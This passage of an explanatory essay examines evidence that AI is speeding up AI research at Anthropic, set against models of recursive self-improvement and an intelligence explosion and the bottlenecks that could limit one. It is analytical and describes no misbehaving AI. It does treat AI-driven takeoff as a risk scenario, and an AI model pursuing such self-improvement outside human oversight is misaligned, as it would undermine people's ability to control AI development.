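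An unusually low starting rate would make the speed-up look much larger than it is. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of about 15, its recent 29 points a year would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times rather than about 1.9. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the main reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration.

It also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could have sped up by less. The true speedup could also be larger than reported. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. Anthropic's models are also close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

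I wouldn't read much into the difference between 1.9 and 2. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a modest speed-up from a doubling.

### What caused it?

More computing power, the simplest explanation, probably did not cause the faster rise in scores. Training compute was already growing quickly, so it could explain the faster rise only if its own growth had sped up. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that its growth did not speed up.

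If compute growth stayed the same, everything else driving progress had to speed up by more than overall progress did. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of effective compute adds five points to the index. At 15 points a year, effective compute doubles three times a year, and perhaps half of that comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. At 29 points a year, it doubles 5.8 times. If larger training runs still supply 1.5 of those doublings, better methods must supply 4.3, nearly three times as many as before. This is why METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Research usually meets diminishing returns, so the other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast.

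AI labour is one such input, but there are others. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours summary of the assessment, says that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

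The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, the acceleration is worth one extra year of progress, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. Without AI, Anthropic would still have made 1.2 years of progress, so AI raised the rate from 1.2 to 2, a progress multiplier of about 1.7 rather than 2. The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.2 for a total speed-up of 1.3, and 2.1 for a speed-up of 3. The true multipliers would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

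The 80% is the least well-supported number in the assessment. METR reached it largely by ruling out other causes, and Anthropic cut most of the reasoning from the public version. Outsiders can check that Anthropic's staff began relying heavily on AI during the same period, but many other things at the company changed then too.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. However, METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in its final view.

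### What Anthropic had reported in August

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

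METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement, "less than two", was consistent with this central estimate but didn't show how close it was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

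The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches extra precautions to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since moved closer to that view. In its filing for a stock-market listing, published the same week as METR's assessment, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

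### Why twelve times the productivity gives only twice the progress

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

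Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain could still be compatible with a doubling of progress. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster, shows how:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the speed-up of that part. If AI makes 55 hours of a 100-hour project 12 times as fast, those 55 hours shrink to about 4.6 and the other 45 don't change. The project then takes about 50 hours, or about half the original time.

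The same calculation explains how staff could double their estimate while the company barely sped up. If AI speeds up those 55 hours sixfold, the whole project goes 1.85 times as fast. At twelvefold it goes 2.0 times as fast, and even if AI did that part instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast. Increasing the share of the work that AI speeds up makes much more difference. If AI sped up 80 of the 100 hours twelvefold, the project would go 3.75 times as fast. Nobody has measured the 55%, which is the share that reconciles the two figures.

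Diminishing returns offer another explanation. AI may help equally with all parts of research, while extra effort yields less and less. If the rate of progress rises with effort to the power of 0.28, twelve times the effort doubles that rate. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If staff became 24 times as productive, progress would be 2.1 times as fast under Amdahl's law with a 55% share, but 2.4 times as fast under diminishing returns. Both probably apply, since researchers also wait for experiments and not every extra experiment is worth running.

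When employees estimate how much AI speeds them up, they may also count work that adds little. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of what they did with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done. Some of it may have been valuable, but someone who makes many extra charts and small tools can feel several times as productive without bringing the next model much closer. Staff also said they could fully delegate 0–20% of their work. Both figures are now well over a year old.

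METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had used that survey to make a different argument, that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, but complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

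### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR has good reason to distrust self-reports. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now dated. It came from older models and from experts working on familiar code, who had the least to gain from help. METR has since studied the question with newer tools and reported the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the first trial who took part again finished their tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, which was also compatible with no effect.

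These later figures probably understate the gain. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed the largest speed-ups. Recruiting people for a fair comparison gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

Developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant to the Slack polls than the slowdown is. In the first trial, developers thought a task took 80% of the usual time when it really took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a twelvefold gain to eightfold, so it can't explain most of the difference between 12 and 2, though people may misjudge much larger gains by much more.

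### What companies measure for themselves

Companies also track signs of automation that don't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. METR argues in a note that the uplift for Anthropic's researchers is nevertheless plausibly more than twofold.

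Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Using ratings made by its own models, it put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that share of the work took the same share of the time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times, even if Claude did its part instantly. Most of any doubling in research speed would have to come from AI help with work that people still lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

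OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at researchers' tasks. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The success rate alone doesn't show how much time the agents save, because people have to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, briefing and checking an agent takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. The agent then saves an average of 0.19 hours per task (6%) at the March success rate and 0.88 hours (29%) at the October rate. In this example, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved, so an agent can go from hardly worth using to clearly useful within a few months.

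OpenAI's overall rate of progress does not show the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's internal index is growing by 16.4 points a year, close to Anthropic's rate before it accelerated. This comparison is rough because the companies use different tests. But if Anthropic has sped up and OpenAI hasn't, that would be another reason for METR's estimate to fall when it includes every company's models. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

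## When would AI research done by AI feed on itself?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but the speedup may not grow to four or eight times. Better models can do more research, but each discovery uses up one of the easier improvements and leaves harder ones. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. Most forecasters compare the two by adapting an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general.

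### The basic condition

Applied to AI software, the equation is:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, measured by how much work the same hardware can do with it, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, captures crowding. Researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, so with a λ of 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. With a β of 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

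Dividing both sides by A gives that percentage growth rate, g:

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

When people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a company needs 78% more researchers each time A doubles just to keep A growing at the same rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. If better software lets the same chips do twice as much work, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then changes as:

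g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. They can also estimate r from past data. When research effort and software have both been growing at steady rates, r is the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research input. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β instead. His r passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has a different value.)

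The link between L and A matters because a human workforce can't grow nearly as quickly as an AI one. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Part of the AI growth comes from new hardware, which the simple model leaves out.

### Slightly above 1 and slightly below

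Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. The table shows what happens next for three values of λ, with β fixed at 0.5.

| λ | r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 11% longer | 8.3 years |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 15 times as long as the first, so on paper, software efficiency becomes infinite after seven and a half years.

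This explosion would begin gradually. The first four doublings would take 6, 5.6, 5.2 and 4.9 months, and nobody measures software efficiency precisely enough to be sure of a trend like that. When r is 0.7, by contrast, efficiency keeps rising but never becomes infinite.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not its initial speed. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort, even a process with an r below 1 would begin with a burst of progress that might be hard to keep up with. If λ is 0.35 and research effort jumps tenfold, progress immediately becomes 2.2 times as fast. It then slows, but returns to its old pace only after software has become about 215 times as efficient. That takes a little over five of the old doubling times, instead of the nearly eight it would have taken at the old pace.

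### Why efficiency can't become infinite

After 50 doublings at an r of 1.2, software would be about a quadrillion times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency would be doubling every six days. It would then have to double infinitely many times in the next twelve weeks. Long before then, some part of the software would reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, researchers can double its efficiency only once.

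Ord lists other possible ceilings. Even the best neural network might fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same chips, and AI might lack the training data to learn certain skills. He argues that the equation can still be useful, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population that later runs out of food. The equation must fail at some point because it predicts infinite growth, but we can't tell from this how far software will have improved by then.

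### The time it takes to go round the loop

Researchers have to build an improvement into a new system before that system can help find the next one. The simple equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time. It may be seconds when an AI redesigns the software tools around a model, months when it improves how the next model is trained, and decades when it helps develop new chip-making equipment.

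Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to A². If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead rises by A² once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of steps.

A quantity that grows in steps can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many steps fit before that date, so the steps must keep getting shorter. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and their speed becomes infinite after four years. The steps also have to shrink quickly enough. If they last one year, then half a year, a third of a year, and so on, the total time has no limit and the quantity never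 becomes infinite. The size of the gain in each step matters much less than how quickly the steps shrink.

In the simple model, an r above 1 means that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. If generation time has a minimum, efficiency still grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, because the quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

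Even a continuous process can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to log(A). A then grows at a rate proportional to A · log(A), so log(A) grows exponentially and A grows doubly exponentially.

In Ord's sketch of an explosion, growth starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. The growth rate then climbs as AI shortens the generation time, and growth is faster than exponential only during this stage. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the software approaches its limits and levels off.

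Progress could still be extremely fast in the middle stages. If each generation is 50% better than the last, capability rises 2.25-fold in a year when a generation takes six months, and about 130-fold when it takes one month.

Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion is hard to recognise from data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits both a curve that becomes vertical and one that never does. Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if an AI's success rate at a type of task reaches 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite. METR's time horizon can become infinite in a similar way, so Ord considers it a poor guide to whether intelligence itself is exploding.

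### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a similar number for AI research:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. The factor χ (chi), between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

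In the simple model, a equals λ, σ equals β and χ equals 1, so R equals r. Adding χ shows how easily a small margin above 1 can disappear. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, R falls below 1 if a company loses more than a sixth of the potential benefit on the way to the next model, perhaps because people can't check the AI's ideas quickly enough.

In Burtsev's version, a company can pass the threshold for the explosion before full automation, provided the people still involved don't hold up too many of the gains.

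The threshold also doesn't correspond to any particular speed of progress. More chips and staff bring gains sooner, but they bring the harder problems sooner too, so R stays the same unless the extra resources also strengthen the feedback. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is therefore consistent with an R above or below 1. A company that had only just passed the threshold would look much like one still below it.

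The length of a development cycle, like Ord's generation time, limits how fast gains can compound. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an improvement can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however much the company spends on research.

Feedback can also have large effects without pushing R above 1. Burtsev simulated a world in which human-level AI takes 24 years without feedback and superintelligence takes another 72. Weak feedback, with R always below 1, shortened these periods to about 21 and 53 years. The strongest feedback he tried shortened them to four and a half years and less than six months. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback is, so he chose values to illustrate different possibilities, and the results aren't forecasts.

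In each of his simulations where R rose above 1, it later fell back, because progress gets harder as software nears the limits of the current approach. A breakthrough such as a new model architecture could raise those limits and set off another burst. Progress might then come in several explosions, rather than the single endless one in the simple model.

The simple model also treats AI research as a single process, but several companies do it and learn from one another. Suppose each gain at one of two labs leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same lab and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each lab alone is below the threshold, but together they have an R of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence took 2.8 years for an open network of labs and 6.1 years for closed labs, even though the closed labs put more effort into research. An investigator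 who studied each company separately could therefore miss that the industry as a whole was close to an explosion.

### When AI does only part of the research

AI doesn't yet do all the research at any company, so the simple model describes a future situation. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of work at METR, derive a condition that applies today. They follow an improvement round the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if:

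(algorithmic gain from more research effort) × (extra research effort from more capable models) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The first term is r. In the simple model, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the other two terms multiply to exactly 1 and only r matters. With partial automation, their product may be well below 1, and then an r of 1.2 isn't enough for progress to accelerate. The product could also be above 1 if better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and then progress could accelerate with an r below 1.

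To estimate the strength of the loop in 2026, the economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed an r of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and Epoch's data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

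The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. If research effort had quadrupled over those 16 points, it would have doubled every eight points, or risen by about 9% per point. That would put the loop at a little over half the strength it needs. The economists think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

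In a loop of that strength, each gain would produce another 56% as large, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips would still eventually improve algorithms more than twice as much as it would without AI's help. But progress would slow down when those outside inputs stopped growing.

The estimate depends heavily on r. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of development, instead of threefold. With research inputs still growing threefold a year, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year while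 efficiency is not, r is lower and the threshold higher.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the economists believe that each ECI point now adds more to research effort than it used to. Anthropic's Slack polls support this, since staff's estimates of their own productivity gain doubled within a few months. At the ECI's recent pace, a 4.5-point gain takes about four months. If total research effort had doubled in that time, the loop would be close to sustaining itself, but effort probably rose by less than the polls suggest.

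Two of the economists, in a note published by METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. I treat the 9% as a reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself by mid-2026, but not as a guide to how far away a self-sustaining loop is.

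Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could be real but temporary. Suppose training a model involves two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage too. They expect the largest gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes many more.

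An acceleration in AI research also doesn't have to spread to everything else. The loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms. An AI's progress in those skills could accelerate while its progress in law or medicine stayed ordinary, especially if those fields lack suitable training data. The simple model can't represent this outcome because A stands for all AI progress, yet Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

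Money can also strengthen the loop, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better ones. The simple model leaves this out by holding hardware fixed. In the economists' extended version, the strengths of the different loops add up, so if the software loop is at 0.56, the economic loops need to supply only the other 0.44 for progress to accelerate. The economic loops would work more slowly, because companies have to sell the models and build the data centres.

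### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the simple model, doubling the number of AI researchers is as good as doubling each researcher's productivity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that a company with enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that's wrong for people, it may be wrong for AI too, and making a mediocre AI cheaper to run won't necessarily help research as much as making it more capable.

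He therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, though people don't normally use the word that way.

If AI becomes more efficient but takes on no new tasks, people still have to do the remaining ones, which limits how much research can speed up. The limit depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it can't at all, Amdahl's law applies, and with people still needed for 20% of tasks, research can go at most five times as fast as it would without AI. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's central estimate, the limit is about 60 times. In both cases, research can't keep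 accelerating unless the human share of tasks keeps shrinking.

If only capability improves, AI takes over more of the research but runs on the same chips, so the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour across more tasks. Research still gets harder, and progress eventually slows.

So acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which replaces the simple model's single condition with two. For efficiency, the condition is essentially r > 1, with the compute needed to run AI replacing the compute needed to train it. For capability, each doubling of cumulative research input must at least double the limit that the remaining human tasks impose.

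Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency figure is close to 1 because AI efficiency and research staff have grown at similar rates, about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
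| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The 49% reflects the ranges Tadepalli chose for noisy and mostly historical data, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more.

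But his capability estimate looks too generous. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. With a doubling every 131 days, the human share would shrink by more than 90% a year. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the models it tested could not design a useful AI evaluation, even though their time horizons were many hours long. If judgement doesn't improve along with the time horizon, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

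The model may also understate what very capable AI could do. Its measure of capability covers only tasks that people can already perform, so an AI with far better research taste than any person counts only as a more efficient researcher, and the human share of tasks never quite reaches zero. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A company could therefore meet both conditions and still have far more AI researchers than experiments it has the computing power to run.

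## What could hold that feedback back?

Published estimates of r, which determines whether progress accelerates in the simple model, fall both above and below 1. Progress might not accelerate even if r is above 1, because the model assumes that AI researchers will always have the computing power, time and judgement to make good use of their numbers.

### Ideas get harder to find

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, according to a 2020 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI software seems to follow the same pattern.

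Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used evidence on how quickly research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns even without additional chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research group that published their paper, puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, leaving aside any deliberate slowdown.

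Forethought's papers are not independent evidence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. A reader complained on the forum LessWrong that the follow-up gave no justification for its estimate of the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel (λ, the numerator of r).

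Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives Epoch AI's own estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. But the uncertainty was very large, and the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

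Counting a field's papers misses ideas from other fields. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, often use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision work that a count of language papers leaves out. If efficiency and the number of counted papers both double four times, r is 1. If a fuller measure of effort had doubled only three times, r would be 1.33.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using the growth of OpenAI's computing power and staff from 2022 to 2025:

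r = growth in efficiency / (s × growth in compute + (1 − s) × growth in staff)

Here s is the share of research money spent on compute, which they estimate at about 0.67. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. The formula uses the equivalent continuous growth rates, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, which give an r of about 0.96. As s rises across their range, from 0.59 to 0.75, r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93.

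The choice of data changes the estimate much more. OpenAI's researchers build on academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise r. The calculation also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill call the evidence for that "quite weak", because progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived.

### Too few experiments

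An AI company uses its chips to train models, run AI researchers and test their ideas. Suppose it has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month and has 1,000 researchers, each of whom runs one. If it gets a million AI researchers but no more chips, it can still run only 1,000 experiments a month. The extra researchers can think harder about which experiments to run and how to design them, but this may not help much.

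Economists describe the problem with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the effective research input, K is computing power for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and α is the weight on compute. ρ determines how easily researchers can replace compute, and is usually converted into an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute fairly well, but if it is below 1, the amount of compute limits Y no matter how many researchers there are.

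The table shows how research input changes when a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute, assuming α is two thirds.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 126 times |

In the first row, even infinitely many researchers would raise research input only 1.5 times.

Ho and Whitfill take the middle row as a baseline. With compute fixed, research input then grows only as the cube root of the number of researchers. This cuts the effective r to a third, which puts all of their estimates below 1. On this assumption, the original r would have to exceed 3 for software progress to keep accelerating.

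Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. Labour and compute were good substitutes in the simpler version, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier models. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better software lets them run more of those on the same chips. But if they must test ideas at close to the size of the newest models, each test needs more compute as the models grow. Four companies over eleven years could provide at most 44 yearly observations, and two of the companies did not exist for most of that time, so the data are only weak evidence about which version is right.

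Both sides of this argument accept that AI could make experiments more efficient. Forethought's imagined sceptic replies that this gain is limited, because once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible, each new idea still takes more experiments to find than the last, and progress slows.

The bottleneck also looks weaker if AI can help produce more chips. Forethought considers two more loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that advances in one research sector can offset diminishing returns in another, and so can higher economic output, which pays for more research. But chip factories take much longer to build than software takes to write, so these loops would contribute more to a slow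 takeoff than to one that lasts a few months.

### Training takes time

Companies often have to train a new model before they can benefit from a better training method, and training from scratch takes months. If each run takes three months, a company can complete at most four successive runs a year, however many researchers it has.

Eth and Davidson think that workarounds could keep the feedback going. If training becomes four times as efficient, for example, a company could double a model's effective compute and still train it in half the time. But a company that puts the whole gain into a bigger model will still wait three months.

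Some improvements don't need a full training run. Forethought's definition of software includes changes made after the main training and better ways to use computing power while a model is answering. A company could introduce several of these between large training runs, though we don't know how much progress they could produce without a new underlying model.

Experiments also take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The simple model ignores this, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a leading researcher such as Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. They describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve at once. This model is more realistic, but its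 parameters are harder to estimate.

The time needed to train models is a stronger argument against AI making this progress within days than against it progressing very quickly over a year. Training time would prevent sustained acceleration only if training runs and experiments couldn't keep getting shorter.

### Research taste

When experiments are scarce, the ability to choose good ones matters more. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a month and one in 50 produces a useful improvement, for a total of 20. If it chose experiments well enough that one in ten worked, it would get 100 improvements from the same chips. An AI that chose experiments better than any person could therefore ease the shortage of compute, but one that chose poorly would waste compute on bad ideas, however tirelessly it worked.

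Current models seem to have weak research taste. METR's staff had models design AI evaluations for them and found none useful. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart of its own research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work but completes none of it autonomously. The chart doesn't show whether poor taste is the reason for this, but it does mean people still choose the direction of the research.

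A model's research taste limits the feedback only if it improves more slowly than the rest of the model's research ability. It might, because finding out whether a research direction was good can take months, which gives a model few chances to learn from its choices. But companies could train a model's judgement on their records of many experiments that worked and many more that failed. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

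### Tasks that people keep

Taste is one example of a more general problem, which is that the tasks AI can't do determine how fast the whole process moves. Economists sometimes call these tasks weak links. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating invention leads to accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. If people must still do some of the work, and that work is important enough, growth stays steady.

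Even then, there could be a very large one-off gain. If people kept only 1% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law implies that research could go up to 100 times as fast, so a year could bring as much progress as a century at the ordinary rate. The weak-link argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt endless acceleration, but a much weaker reason to doubt a dangerous burst. It also depends on the last human tasks resisting automation for a long time, and on companies being unable to reorganise their research to need less of them.

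In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), for example, the blogger dynomight writes that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, yet it makes him only about 50% more productive, because he still has to think of theorems to prove and reorganise the results to make them clear. If AI did its share instantly, a 50% gain would mean that this share used to take a third of his time, so making AI even faster at it would hardly help him.

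He also doubts that people will keep working in the old way. He argues that if batteries became a hundred times cheaper, people would change the energy system rather than just pay less for the same one. He expects that mathematics could go a lot faster with a person still involved, but there is some limit to the speed as long as that person has to understand the results.

### Naam's calculation

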